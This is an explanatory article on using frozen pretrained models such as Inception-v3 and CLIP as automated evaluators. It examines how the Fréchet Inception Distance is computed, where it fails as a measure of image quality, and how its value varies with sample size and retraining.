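# Pretrained models as automated evaluators: Fréchet distances, robustness scores and their validity

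## Scoring one model's output with another model

An automated evaluator is a trained model that researchers use to score another model's output. The best-known one, used to score image generators, is Inception-v3, a neural network originally trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A researcher produces 50,000 images with the generator and passes both these and a set of real photographs through Inception-v3. The network's weights, the internal numbers set by training, stay fixed, or *frozen*, throughout. The researcher then compares the two sets of results to get a single number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

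*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to show that its new training method worked. On a collection of celebrity faces, the method lowered FID from 21.4 to 12.5. FID has stayed in use longer than the method, and *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) calls it the "de facto arbiter of image generation" and notes that a shift of half a point reorders the leaderboard.

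Inception-v3 is a *pretrained* network, meaning that it had already been trained for another purpose before anyone used it for scoring. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs (about 1.2 million in the usual version). The network normally ends by naming a category, but Heusel and colleagues stop one stage earlier, when it has reduced the image to 2,048 numbers. A network used in this way is an *encoder*, and the 2,048 numbers are the image's *features*. Training determined what each number represents by keeping whatever helped to tell the categories apart. Features are a better basis for comparison than pixels. Two photographs of the same breed of dog may not share a single pixel value, but their features will tend to be close.

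Fifty thousand lists of features are too many to compare one by one, so the researcher summarises them with a mean and a covariance. The *mean* is the average of each of the 2,048 numbers over the whole set. The *covariance* is a 2,048 by 2,048 table of how much each number varies from image to image and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose one number were high for grass and another for dogs, though real features are rarely that simple. The means would reflect how much grass and how many dogs the set contains, and the covariance would reflect whether grass and dogs tend to appear in the same images. The researcher computes the same two summaries for the *reference set* of real images, usually the ones the generator trained on. The Fréchet distance combines the two means and two covariances into one number, which is zero when both the means and the covariances match exactly.

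### Three jobs for a frozen evaluator

FID compares a set of generated outputs with a reference set and gives one number for the whole collection. It is a *set-level score*, so no single image has an FID. If a generator produced the same flawless photograph of a beagle 50,000 times, anyone shown one copy would accept it as real, but the FID would be very poor because the set has no variation and every entry in its covariance table is zero. Dufour and colleagues point out that FID can also shift on differences too small for a person to perceive. With a suitable encoder in place of Inception-v3, researchers use the same method on generated video, music and molecules.

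**Scoring one output.** *CLIPScore* (2021) measures how well a caption fits an image. It uses CLIP, a pretrained pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar features. The score is the rescaled cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Unlike most earlier caption scores, which counted the words a caption shared with human-written captions, CLIPScore doesn't require human captions for each image.

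A number of this sort is a *per-output score*. To grade a whole captioning system, researchers average it over a dataset, as *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes. The average summarizes a whole set but, unlike a set-level score, it doesn't compare the images with one another. The 50,000 identical beagles, each with the caption "a beagle", would all get the same good score, so their average would also be good.

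Large language models now often evaluate text, a practice known as "LLM as a judge". The model receives a summary or an answer with written instructions, and returns a grade, a ranking of several candidates, or an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews this practice.

A robustness test measures whether a model still gets the right answer after someone has changed its input, for instance by redrawing a photograph of a dog in another style. Such a change is called a *perturbation*, and the test is fair only if the altered picture still shows a dog. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* that small perturbations test very little, but large ones may change the correct answer. People could check every altered image by hand, but this is expensive. Zhang and colleagues instead use three frozen models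 and keep an altered image only if a majority of them still give it the original label.

The frozen models take an altered input and its original answer and return a yes or no. This decides which inputs are kept, and the model under test is then graded on how it performs on them. This makes the frozen models' mistakes harder to spot than in the other two jobs. If they accept a picture that no longer looks like a dog, a tested model loses marks for correctly answering "not a dog". Tests of this general kind exist for text too. *RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tests programs that pick out names in sentences. It replaces the names, for example "Beijing" with "Bari", and uses a frozen language model to propose new words around them.

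### Why researchers use them

People can judge the images instead, and for a single generator this is inexpensive. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test in which 30 paid evaluators each try to distinguish 50 real images from 50 generated ones. The test takes each person ten minutes and costs $60 in total.

Human evaluation becomes expensive when it has to be repeated. Heusel and colleagues computed FID every 1,000 training updates to track a generator's improvement. One of their runs lasted 225,000 updates, which required 225 scores. At $60 each, human evaluations would have cost $13,500 for that run, and they ran every setting eight times. Comparing many generators is also expensive. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, needed more than 1,000 paid participants and 207,000 responses to rank 41 generators.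 By comparison, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that computing all its scores over 50,176 generated images took 3 to 7 hours on one graphics card. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) adds that developers often use image quality to decide when to stop training, and human evaluation is unsuited to that.

People are also badly placed to measure the variety of a large set of images. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) notes that studies with crowd workers tend to stick to properties visible in a single image and leave out properties of the collection, such as its variety. Nobody can hold 50,000 pictures in mind and notice that a tenth of the dog breeds are missing, so a set-level score can add information about variety that a human panel would struggle to provide.

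The last reason is comparability. Researchers who run human evaluations recruit different people and word the question differently, and Zhou and colleagues complain that such details can change the results drastically. A frozen network doesn't change, so an FID from 2017 and one from 2026 at least use the same encoder. Dufour and colleagues give the decade of comparable numbers as one reason why FID still dominates despite its well-known faults. This reason for keeping a score has little to do with its quality, since an author who switches to a better one loses most of the earlier results to compare against.

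### What the word "quality" assumes

Papers often treat FID as a measure of image quality. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody can measure an abstract concept directly. Someone first has to choose an explicit definition, then build an instrument that fits the definition, and either step can go wrong. Quality is a concept of this kind. The definition implicit in FID is roughly "has the same mean and covariance of Inception features as the reference set", and to call the result quality is to assume that

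- Inception features capture what people notice in a picture (Stein and colleagues single this out as the implicit assumption behind the standard practice);
- a mean and a covariance are enough of a summary;
- the reference set is what the generator ought to resemble.

Each of these may hold for one use and fail for another. Wallach and colleagues say researchers must check an instrument again whenever they use it in a new context. X-rays, for example, are very different from the images a network sees when it is trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

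FID's definition also fixes how much variety counts relative to the look of each image, and image generators have a control, called *guidance*, that trades one for the other. Most of the experiments on FID involve diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually in a series of *sampling steps*. More steps usually give better images but take longer. At each step, a model with guidance makes one prediction that uses the requested class or prompt and one that ignores it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Stronger guidance gives images that fit the request more closely but vary less.

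*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this form of guidance and measured its effect on the scores. The table gives the results for one model at 256 sampling steps. The Inception Score is an older set-level score, computed from an Inception network's category predictions without a reference set; higher is better.

| Guidance strength | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
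| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

By FID the best setting is 0.3 and the worst is 4. By the Inception Score 4 is the best of all. Neither score is malfunctioning. Strong guidance produces images that a classifier can name with great confidence, which raises the Inception Score, and it strips out variety that the real photographs have, which worsens FID. Which setting gives the highest "quality" depends on which definition one had in mind. (The number of steps mattered less. At strength 0.3, going from 128 steps to 256 improved FID from 3.04 to 2.43, and going on to 1,024 changed nothing.)

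### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, and they assess the reliability and validity of a measurement separately. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) quotes a short version of each question, "can it be repeated?" for *reliability* and "is it right?" for *validity*.

Measuring height illustrates reliability. If an adult's measured height changes by several inches from one day to the next, the measurement is unreliable, perhaps because the person wore shoes on only some days.

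To illustrate validity, Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that American healthcare systems use to choose patients for extra-care programs. The programs are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, and many of the models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Costs are easy to look up, and the same records produce the same ranking every time, but the patients are ranked by cost rather than need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for enrolment were Black.

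According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity. Averaging over many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. Many readings from a sound ruler will average close to a person's true height. But a thousand heights copied from dating websites, another example from Jacobs and Wallach, will average too tall because people there overstate their height, men more than women.

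FID has both problems. A frozen network gives the same score every time for the same images and software. But the score changes if the researcher draws new images from the generator, and Dufour and colleagues found that it changes more if the researcher retrains the generator from the same recipe with different random seeds. Averaging over enough repeated runs removes this random error.

The systematic error shows up when FID is used to score real images. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs kept apart from the training set, against the training images and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. By this measure their images are more realistic than real photographs, but Yang and colleagues point out that they are still clearly distinguishable from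 real ones. This can happen because a low FID requires only that a set of images match the mean and covariance of the training images' features. A generator can match these more closely than a new set of photographs does and still produce images with visible faults.

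## How the Fréchet distance is computed and what it cannot see

FID replaced an earlier score that used the same network, and its design is best understood as a repair of that score. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) tested changes to the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. To see whether the changes helped, they first paid people online to tell real images from generated ones. The results changed drastically when the annotators got feedback on their mistakes and so learned where to look for flaws. They proposed the *Inception Score* as an automatic alternative.

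### The Inception Score

The Inception Score starts from the network's category predictions. For an image x, these are a probability p(y|x) for each of the 1,000 categories y. The average of these probabilities over all the generated images is p(y), the overall mix of categories in the set. The score is

IS = exp( average over all x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they match. For one image, it is the sum over all categories of p(y|x) × ln( p(y|x) / p(y) ).

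If the only categories are cat and dog, half the generated images show each, and the network assigns 100% probability to the right category every time, each image contributes ln 2 and the score is 2. If the network assigns only 90%, the score drops to 1.44. If every image is a dog, each image's probabilities equal the overall mix and the score is 1, the minimum. A set of grey blurs also scores 1 if the network assigns each blur 50% cat and 50% dog. A high score needs confident predictions that differ from image to image. Salimans and colleagues took the confidence as a sign of recognisable objects and the differences as a sign of variety. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the maximum with 1,000 categories is 1,000.

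There was some evidence that the Inception Score agreed with human judgment. Salimans and colleagues showed annotators an even mix of real and generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The annotators sorted 78.7% of them correctly, while the researchers managed over 95%. When the researchers kept only the 1% of generated images with the best Inception Score, the annotators' accuracy fell to 71.4%. The best-scoring images were somewhat harder to spot, but the annotators still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

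The main weakness is the lack of a reference set. In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, the real data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, and a classifier predicts which curve each number came from. The classifier's confidence increases with the number's distance from zero, so the generator with the best possible score produces only enormous positive and negative numbers, which look nothing like the real data. Even a generator that spreads its output evenly between −100 and 100 scores better than the real data.

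Barratt and Sharma then did much the same with images. For each of the network's 1,000 categories, they started from random pixels and adjusted the image until the network was almost certain it belonged to that category. The resulting images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10. Salimans and colleagues had warned about this and recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion.

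### From category predictions to means and covariances

Heusel and colleagues wanted a score that compares generated images with real ones. They start from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when enough different functions have the same average under both. If the functions are powers and products of the data, the first set of averages gives the mean, the second gives the covariance, and later sets describe properties such as skew and heavy tails. Heusel and colleagues apply this to the 2,048 Inception features but use only the mean and the covariance, "for practical reasons". Most of the limitations described below result from leaving out the later averages.

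A mean and a covariance don't determine a distribution, so Heusel and colleagues assume a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to 2,048 dimensions. They chose it because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it adds the least further structure.

They tested the new score by damaging a set of celebrity face photographs in six ways: adding noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or scattered black and white pixels, and replacing some of the faces with ImageNet photographs. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The difference is clearest in the sixth case. Mixing in ImageNet photographs makes the set a worse sample of faces, but the set then covers more of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which by itself raises the Inception Score.

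### The formula

Let μ₁ and Σ₁ be the mean and covariance of the reference set's features, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the generated set. The Fréchet distance is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists of 2,048 averages. It is large when the typical generated image has different features from the typical real one.

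The second term compares the spreads. Tr stands for the trace, the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The diagonal of a covariance table holds the variance of each feature, so Tr Σ₁ is the total spread of the real features and Tr Σ₂ that of the generated ones. (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ is a matrix square root, the table that gives Σ₁Σ₂ when multiplied by itself, and it is what the two spreads have in common. If the two covariances are identical, the square root is just Σ₁, and Σ₁ + Σ₁ − 2Σ₁ leaves nothing. (Strictly, the formula gives the square of a distance, and the squared value is what papers report.)

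With a single feature the tables shrink to single variances, σ₁² and σ₂². The second term becomes σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁σ₂, which is (σ₁ − σ₂)², so

FD = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

This is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The table compares several distributions with the standard normal N(0,1), which has mean 0 and variance 1.

| Compared with N(0,1) | From the means | From the spreads | FD |
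| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N(1,4): mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| N(1,1): shifted, same spread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N(0,4): same mean, twice the spread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always exactly 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin that pays +1 or −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two or more features, the formula also measures differences in how they vary together. Suppose the grass and dog features again each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets of images. Their correlation is 0.6 in the real photographs, since dogs are often on lawns, and −0.6 in the generated ones. The FD is 0 for each feature alone but 0.8 for the two together.

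The distance is also the smallest mean squared displacement that turns one Gaussian into the other. If N(0,1) is a heap of sand to be reshaped into N(1,4), the best plan moves a grain at position x to 1 + 2x. A grain at 0 moves to 1, a squared displacement of 1. A grain at 1 moves to 3, a squared displacement of 4, and a grain at −1 stays where it is. The average over the whole heap is 2, the same as in the table. Other plans build the same heap with a larger average. Moving x to 1 − 2x, for instance, gives an average of 10 because most grains cross to the far side.

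### One number for opposite faults

Three very different generators in the table have an FD of 1. One is off-centre, one is too varied, and one produces the same thing every time. Both *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) criticise FID for merging variety and resemblance to real data into a single value.

Real generators can also produce sets of images that have nearly the same FID but different faults. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, used the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 to generate 500 images of one ImageNet category at several strengths of guidance. FID was 121.0 at the weakest setting and 121.3 at the strongest. Chen also measured precision (roughly, the share of generated images whose features land among those of real images) and recall (the share of real images whose features land among those of generated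 ones). From the weakest setting to the strongest, precision rose from 0.41 to 0.77 and recall fell from 0.73 to 0.11. Many images made with the weakest guidance were unlike real photographs, while those made with the strongest were more plausible but covered very little of the real variety.

### Different data with the same mean and covariance

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A fair coin that gives +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard normal, so the FD between them is zero, even though the coin gives only two values and the normal can give any real number. The sand-moving cost between the actual distributions is about 0.40. The formula gives zero because it compares the Gaussians fitted to each distribution, and here both fits are N(0,1).

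Chen proves that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and so an FID of zero between them. If the original is not Gaussian, the Gaussian with its mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, independent coin flips, one for each direction in which the data vary, can be scaled and shifted to match it. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) is therefore wrong to state that "A vanishing FID means the two distributions agree", although identical distributions do have an FID of zero, given enough samples.

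This can matter in practice because Inception features are not very close to Gaussian. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) plots randomly chosen features over ImageNet photographs. The network sets negative values to zero before averaging them into features, so no feature is negative, and the plots have a spike near zero where a bell curve would have a left-hand slope. As *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out, training also pulls photographs of the same category together and pushes different categories apart, so the features of a varied set form several clusters, whereas a Gaussian has a single peak. If a generator drops a whole cluster, the mean and covariance still change and its FID goes up, but subtler faults within or between clusters may leave FID unchanged.

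According to the same paper, the summary keeps (n² + n)/2 + n numbers for n features. For 2,048 features, that is about 2.1 million numbers, which would be hard to match by accident but can be matched deliberately.

Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels on a side, and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features in a frozen Inception network approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. At three colour values per pixel, this gave him about 6.3 million numbers to adjust, which left plenty of freedom. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs outside the reference set scored worse, at 58.6. When he repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

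The high FID of 58.6 for real photographs comes mostly from the small sample. The features have 2,048 dimensions, but 512 images can vary around their mean in at most 511 directions. Two separate sets of 512 photographs vary in partly different directions, and this mismatch raises the FID. Chen compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with other real CIFAR-10 photographs and got FIDs of 121.0 with 200 images in each set, 24.3 with 2,000 and 1.99 with 25,000.

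The comparison is also somewhat biased against the photographs, as Chen acknowledges. He fitted the noise to the same reference set he used for scoring, including chance features of the pictures in it, while the real photographs were not fitted to that set. The gap between 24.7 and 58.6 therefore reflects both a small sample and a real blind spot in the metric.

Another of his experiments separates them. Chen took an artificial two-humped distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, and drew samples from it without fitting them to any particular reference sample. With 2,000 samples the artificial features got an FID of 24.5, against 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000 they got 2.00, against 1.99. The artificial features no longer beat the real ones, but FID can't tell them apart, and more data doesn't help. (Chen's own proposed test, ZID, separates the two easily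 at 2,000.)

The experiments show that a low FID alone does not guarantee recognisable images, so someone has to look at the images as well. They don't imply that ordinary generators produce noise with a good FID. Chen had to target the mean and covariance directly to get that result, and a generator trained for something else has no particular reason to produce it.

### Which differences make up an FID

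Even when FID reflects a real difference, it doesn't show what the difference is. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses the sand-moving picture to split FID into parts. In 2,048 dimensions, the optimal plan is again a shift and a stretch, which sends a point x to μ₂ + A(x − μ₁). The matrix A replaces the factor 2 from the one-dimensional example.

Each point's move is an arrow in feature space, and the FD is the average squared length of these arrows. By Pythagoras's theorem, an arrow's squared length is the sum of its squared components along any full set of perpendicular directions. The average squared component along each direction is that direction's share, and the 2,048 shares add up exactly to the FD. Lee and Kim choose the directions so that the first has the largest possible share, the second has the largest possible share of what remains, and so on. These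 directions are the eigenvectors of the arrows' second-moment matrix. Lee and Kim also apply the method to video and protein generators, but the image case bears most directly on FID.

They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. The reference set was 30,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects, and they generated one image for each caption. With 50 sampling steps, the FID was 14.6. The first direction accounted for 24.0% of it, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%. An even split over 2,048 directions would give each about 0.05%.

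To interpret the first direction in feature space, Lee and Kim listed 24 photographic concepts, each with two opposite descriptions, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP, the paired image and text encoder, to select the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each description. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gave the concept's direction. They then looked for the combination of a few concepts that best reproduced the first direction. "Composition simplicity" had the largest weight, 0.55, followed by depth of field at 0.12. The generated images therefore lean towards single, uncluttered subjects more than COCO's photographs do.

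The name fits the direction less closely than the percentages suggest. The combination of concepts has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the direction, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the simplicity concept alone accounts for only 10.9% of the FID. The dominance of one direction is also less surprising than it seems, because a gap between two means always lies along one line, however many features contribute to it, and Lee and Kim report that this direction is almost exactly that line (cosine 0.99). More precisely, the largest single part of this FID is a difference in averages, and much of that difference has to do with simple composition.

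### More sampling steps, better images, worse FID

The method is meant to explain why FID can get worse with extra sampling steps, even though these steps reduce the numerical error in each image and so should help. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) raised the number of steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, in increments of five, and scored the images with ImageReward, a model trained to predict which images people prefer for a given prompt. ImageReward scores generally improved with more steps, but FID against COCO got worse.

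Lee and Kim kept the decomposition's directions from the 50-step comparison fixed and tracked each one's share across the eight settings. The first direction accounted for 66% of the increase in FID, and the second and third for 3% and 2%. With more steps, the average generated image moved further towards a simple composition and away from COCO. The 66% is a share of the net increase, to which the first 440 or so directions together added 162%. The remaining 1,600 subtracted 62%, because the generated images varied slightly less along them. The simplicity concept alone accounts for about two fifths of the rise.

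If this explanation is right, the effect should reverse for a reference set of simple pictures, and it does. Both papers report the same comparison for six reference sets. The two right-hand columns, from Lee and Pak, give the R² of FID with precision and with recall across the eight settings, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Reference set | Contents | FID with more steps | R² with precision | R² with recall |
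| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ | Faces | Improves | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | Improves | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MJHQ-30K | Images chosen for their looks | Nearly flat | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | Worsens | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Flickr30K | Captioned everyday photographs | Worsens | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| COCO | Captioned everyday scenes | Worsens | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Although the prompts differed between the six comparisons, extra steps moved the average generated image in a broadly similar direction in all of them, towards the face photographs and away from the everyday scenes. The same change to the generator therefore counts as an improvement or a decline depending on which photographs its images are compared with.

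Lee and Pak attribute the pattern to how tightly each reference set clusters in feature space. They find that this density accounts for 71% of the variation between sets in how FID responds to extra steps, but they tested only six datasets, two of which are faces, so the result is suggestive at most. They recommend using FID with concentrated sets such as FFHQ, which doesn't help much with a general text-to-image model. For such models, they suggest reporting the geometry of the reference set next to the score.

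Guidance produces the same conflict. Lee and Kim cite earlier Stable Diffusion 1.5 results in which stronger guidance improved ImageReward while FID against COCO got steadily worse. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar result for MeanFlow, a generator that can produce an image in one step. The guidance setting with the best FID lowered the Inception Score, the CLIP score and PickScore, which, like ImageReward, is trained to predict human preferences. MeanFlow's images had visibly distorted faces at an FID as low as 3.85.

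### Was FID ever meant to measure image quality?

A defender of FID can answer that none of these conflicts is a fault, because FID is meant to compare distributions. If real COCO photographs are cluttered and the generated ones are tidy, the two sets differ and the score should reflect that, however nice the tidy pictures are. Heusel and colleagues introduce the score with the remark that a generative model should produce data that match the observed data, and they derive it as a distance between distributions. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) already noted that FID doesn't directly assess visual quality. The defender might add that ImageReward is only a model's guess at what people like and ignores whether a set of images is varied.

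This defence largely holds against the experiments with sampling steps, because ImageReward and FID measure different things and need not always move together. It is weaker against Chen's results. With the noise images and the two-humped features, FID fails at comparing distributions, which is the job the defence assigns to it. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) describes FID more exactly as comparing Gaussian approximations of the two distributions after a learned embedding. The defence would hold for that narrower claim, but hardly anyone cares about that comparison for its own sake.

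Heusel and colleagues also make a claim about image quality by presenting FID as consistent with human judgement, but their evidence is the six kinds of damage to celebrity faces, not a set of human ratings. Obvious damage is an easy test because noise and black rectangles both make pictures worse and move them away from the reference set. The hard cases are those where quality and closeness to the reference set do not change together, as with extra sampling steps on COCO. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* describes FID carefully but immediately afterwards recommends reading it as "a practical image-quality metric".

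That reading affects which methods people adopt. Lee and Kim point out that people accept a new sampling method, or a faster version of a generator, once its FID is as low as before, because they assume that quality hasn't dropped. Cutting Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 50 steps to 15 would pass that test on COCO, since it improved FID, but it also lowered the ImageReward score.

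## How much the score changes with samples, training runs and image processing

An FID depends on how many images the researcher generates, on chance in training and sampling, and on how the software shrinks and saves the images. Averaging repeated measurements reduces only the effect of chance. A team that adopts a faster sampler because its FID is as low as before is assuming that both scores would be about the same if someone measured them again, which may not hold.

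### Why small samples score too high

Chen compared real photographs with one another and found that small samples raise FID. The reason is easiest to see with a perfect generator, whose true FID is 0. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) that the estimate can then be positive but never negative, so its average must be above 0.

The same thing happens when the true FID is above 0. The average of N feature lists misses the generator's true mean by a random amount. The misses go in all directions, but the formula squares them, so they can't cancel. In the part of the formula that compares means, the excess is exactly the total variance of the generated features divided by N. The part that compares spreads adds an excess of its own, because the square root it subtracts comes out too small on average. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased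 FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, write the result as

average FID from N images = FID∞ + K/N + smaller terms

where FID∞ is the score from unlimited images and K is a constant that depends on the generator.

The main problem is that K depends on the generator, so using the same N for every generator doesn't make a comparison fair. Suppose there is only one feature, the reference is N(0,1), and we score each generator from 10 samples. A perfect generator gets an average FD of 0.155. A generator with slightly too little variety (a standard deviation of 0.9) has a true FD of 0.01 but averages 0.140, so the worse generator gets the better score. Its samples vary less, so sampling error adds less to its score. With 100 samples, the averages are 0.015 and 0.023, which is the right order. Ten samples per feature is not far-fetched, since 50,000 images for 2,048 features is only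 about 24 images per feature.

Bińkowski and colleagues built an example with 2,048 features in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong ranking. Repeated estimates agreed closely with one another but were all far from the true value, so a narrow error bar doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N, where N is the number of samples, for four GANs and got straight lines with very different slopes. The four were trained on different data, which weakens that comparison, but they also trained two copies of one GAN separately and found that the ranking of the copies changed with N.

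Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that nobody should compare generators by ordinary FID seems too strict. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) scored the same methods with 25,000 and with 50,000 images. The smaller sample raised FID by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the ranking stayed the same. Using a finite sample distorts a comparison only if it raises one generator's FID more than the other's, and in this case the difference was small. It would not reverse a gap of several points, but it might reverse a gap of a tenth of a point.

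The excess distorts scores more when the groups are small. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) computes a Fréchet distance for separate demographic groups, using an encoder for medical images. With the generator and the pool of images fixed, reducing the sample from 600 images to 150 raised the distance by 12.3%, and reducing it to 60 raised it by 25.1%. A kernel-based distance on the same images barely changed. At 50 images, the rise in the Fréchet distance ranged from 14.6% to 49.1%, depending on the group and the model. The rarest groups have the fewest images, so a generator will seem to serve them worse even if it serves all groups equally well.

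### Extrapolating to unlimited images

If FID is a straight line in 1/N, a researcher can measure it at several values of N and extend the line to 1/N = 0. Chong and Forsyth do it as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images, pass them through Inception-v3 and store the features. The reference mean and covariance stay the same throughout.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal intervals from 5,000 to 50,000.
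3. For each size n, shuffle the stored features, take the first n and compute an FID from them.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 points, with 1/n on the horizontal axis and FID on the vertical axis.
5. Read off the height of the line at 1/n = 0. This is the estimate of FID∞.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new images to see how much the estimate varies.

Halving the sample from 50,000 to 25,000 images doubles the excess, K/N, so the score rises by as much as the excess at 50,000. In the comparison of sampling methods above, the increase was 0.66. If the excess does follow K/N, the scores from 50,000 images were still about 0.66 too high, and a method that scored 3.00 with 50,000 images and 3.66 with 25,000 would have an FID∞ of about 2.34.

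The sizes are evenly spaced in n because even spacing in 1/n would put most of the points at small sizes, where FID is noisiest. Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, then measuring it. The predictions were close for all the GANs they tried, but nobody can check the value at infinity this way. They also recommend replacing the generator's random starting noise with a Sobol sequence, a set of points that fills the space more evenly. For one GAN this cut the standard deviation over 50 repeats from 0.058 to 0.044.

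The correction accounts only for the number of generated images. It does not fix the error from a reference set that is too small, and the corrected score still describes only one trained network.

### Retraining the same model

Most researchers want to show that a training method is better, which is a claim about every network the method might produce. Dufour and colleagues measured how much those networks differ. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a close relative of the diffusion models described earlier, on ImageNet with the same recipe but different random seeds. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network without guidance, which gave them 250 FIDs for what researchers would normally treat as one model.

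The average score was 34.74, and scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.137 across ten scores from the same network and 0.438 across the 25 networks' average scores, about 3.2 times as much. Drawing ten times as many sets of images from one network would cut the sampling noise by a factor of about three but would not change the differences between networks.

Training a network of this kind has three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training images, and the noise added to those images at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied each source while holding the other two fixed.

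| What differs | Standard deviation of FID |
| --- | --- |
| All three ingredients | 0.438 |
| Only the noise during training | 0.336 |
| Only the starting weights | 0.294 |
| Only the order of the data | 0.221 |
| Nothing except rounding in the hardware | 0.047 |
| Same network, new images | 0.137 |

If the three ingredients acted independently, their combined effect would be about 0.50 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The measured total is smaller, so their effects overlap. In the control with identical seeds, the only remaining differences were tiny rounding differences between graphics cards. These built up until the networks' weights differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, yet the FID varied by only 0.047, and some of that is probably sampling noise left after averaging ten scores.

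A lab also can't find lucky starting weights and reuse them. Dufour and colleagues tried ten sets of starting weights, each with the same 15 combinations of data order and training noise. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15.

Suppose two labs each train this model once with exactly the same recipe and compute one FID. Each score contains both training noise and sampling noise, so its standard deviation is √(0.438² + 0.137²), or 0.46. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.46, or 0.65. If the scores follow a bell curve, as they roughly do in the paper's data, they will differ by more than half a point 44% of the time and by more than a full point 12% of the time. If each lab averages the scores from five training runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.29.

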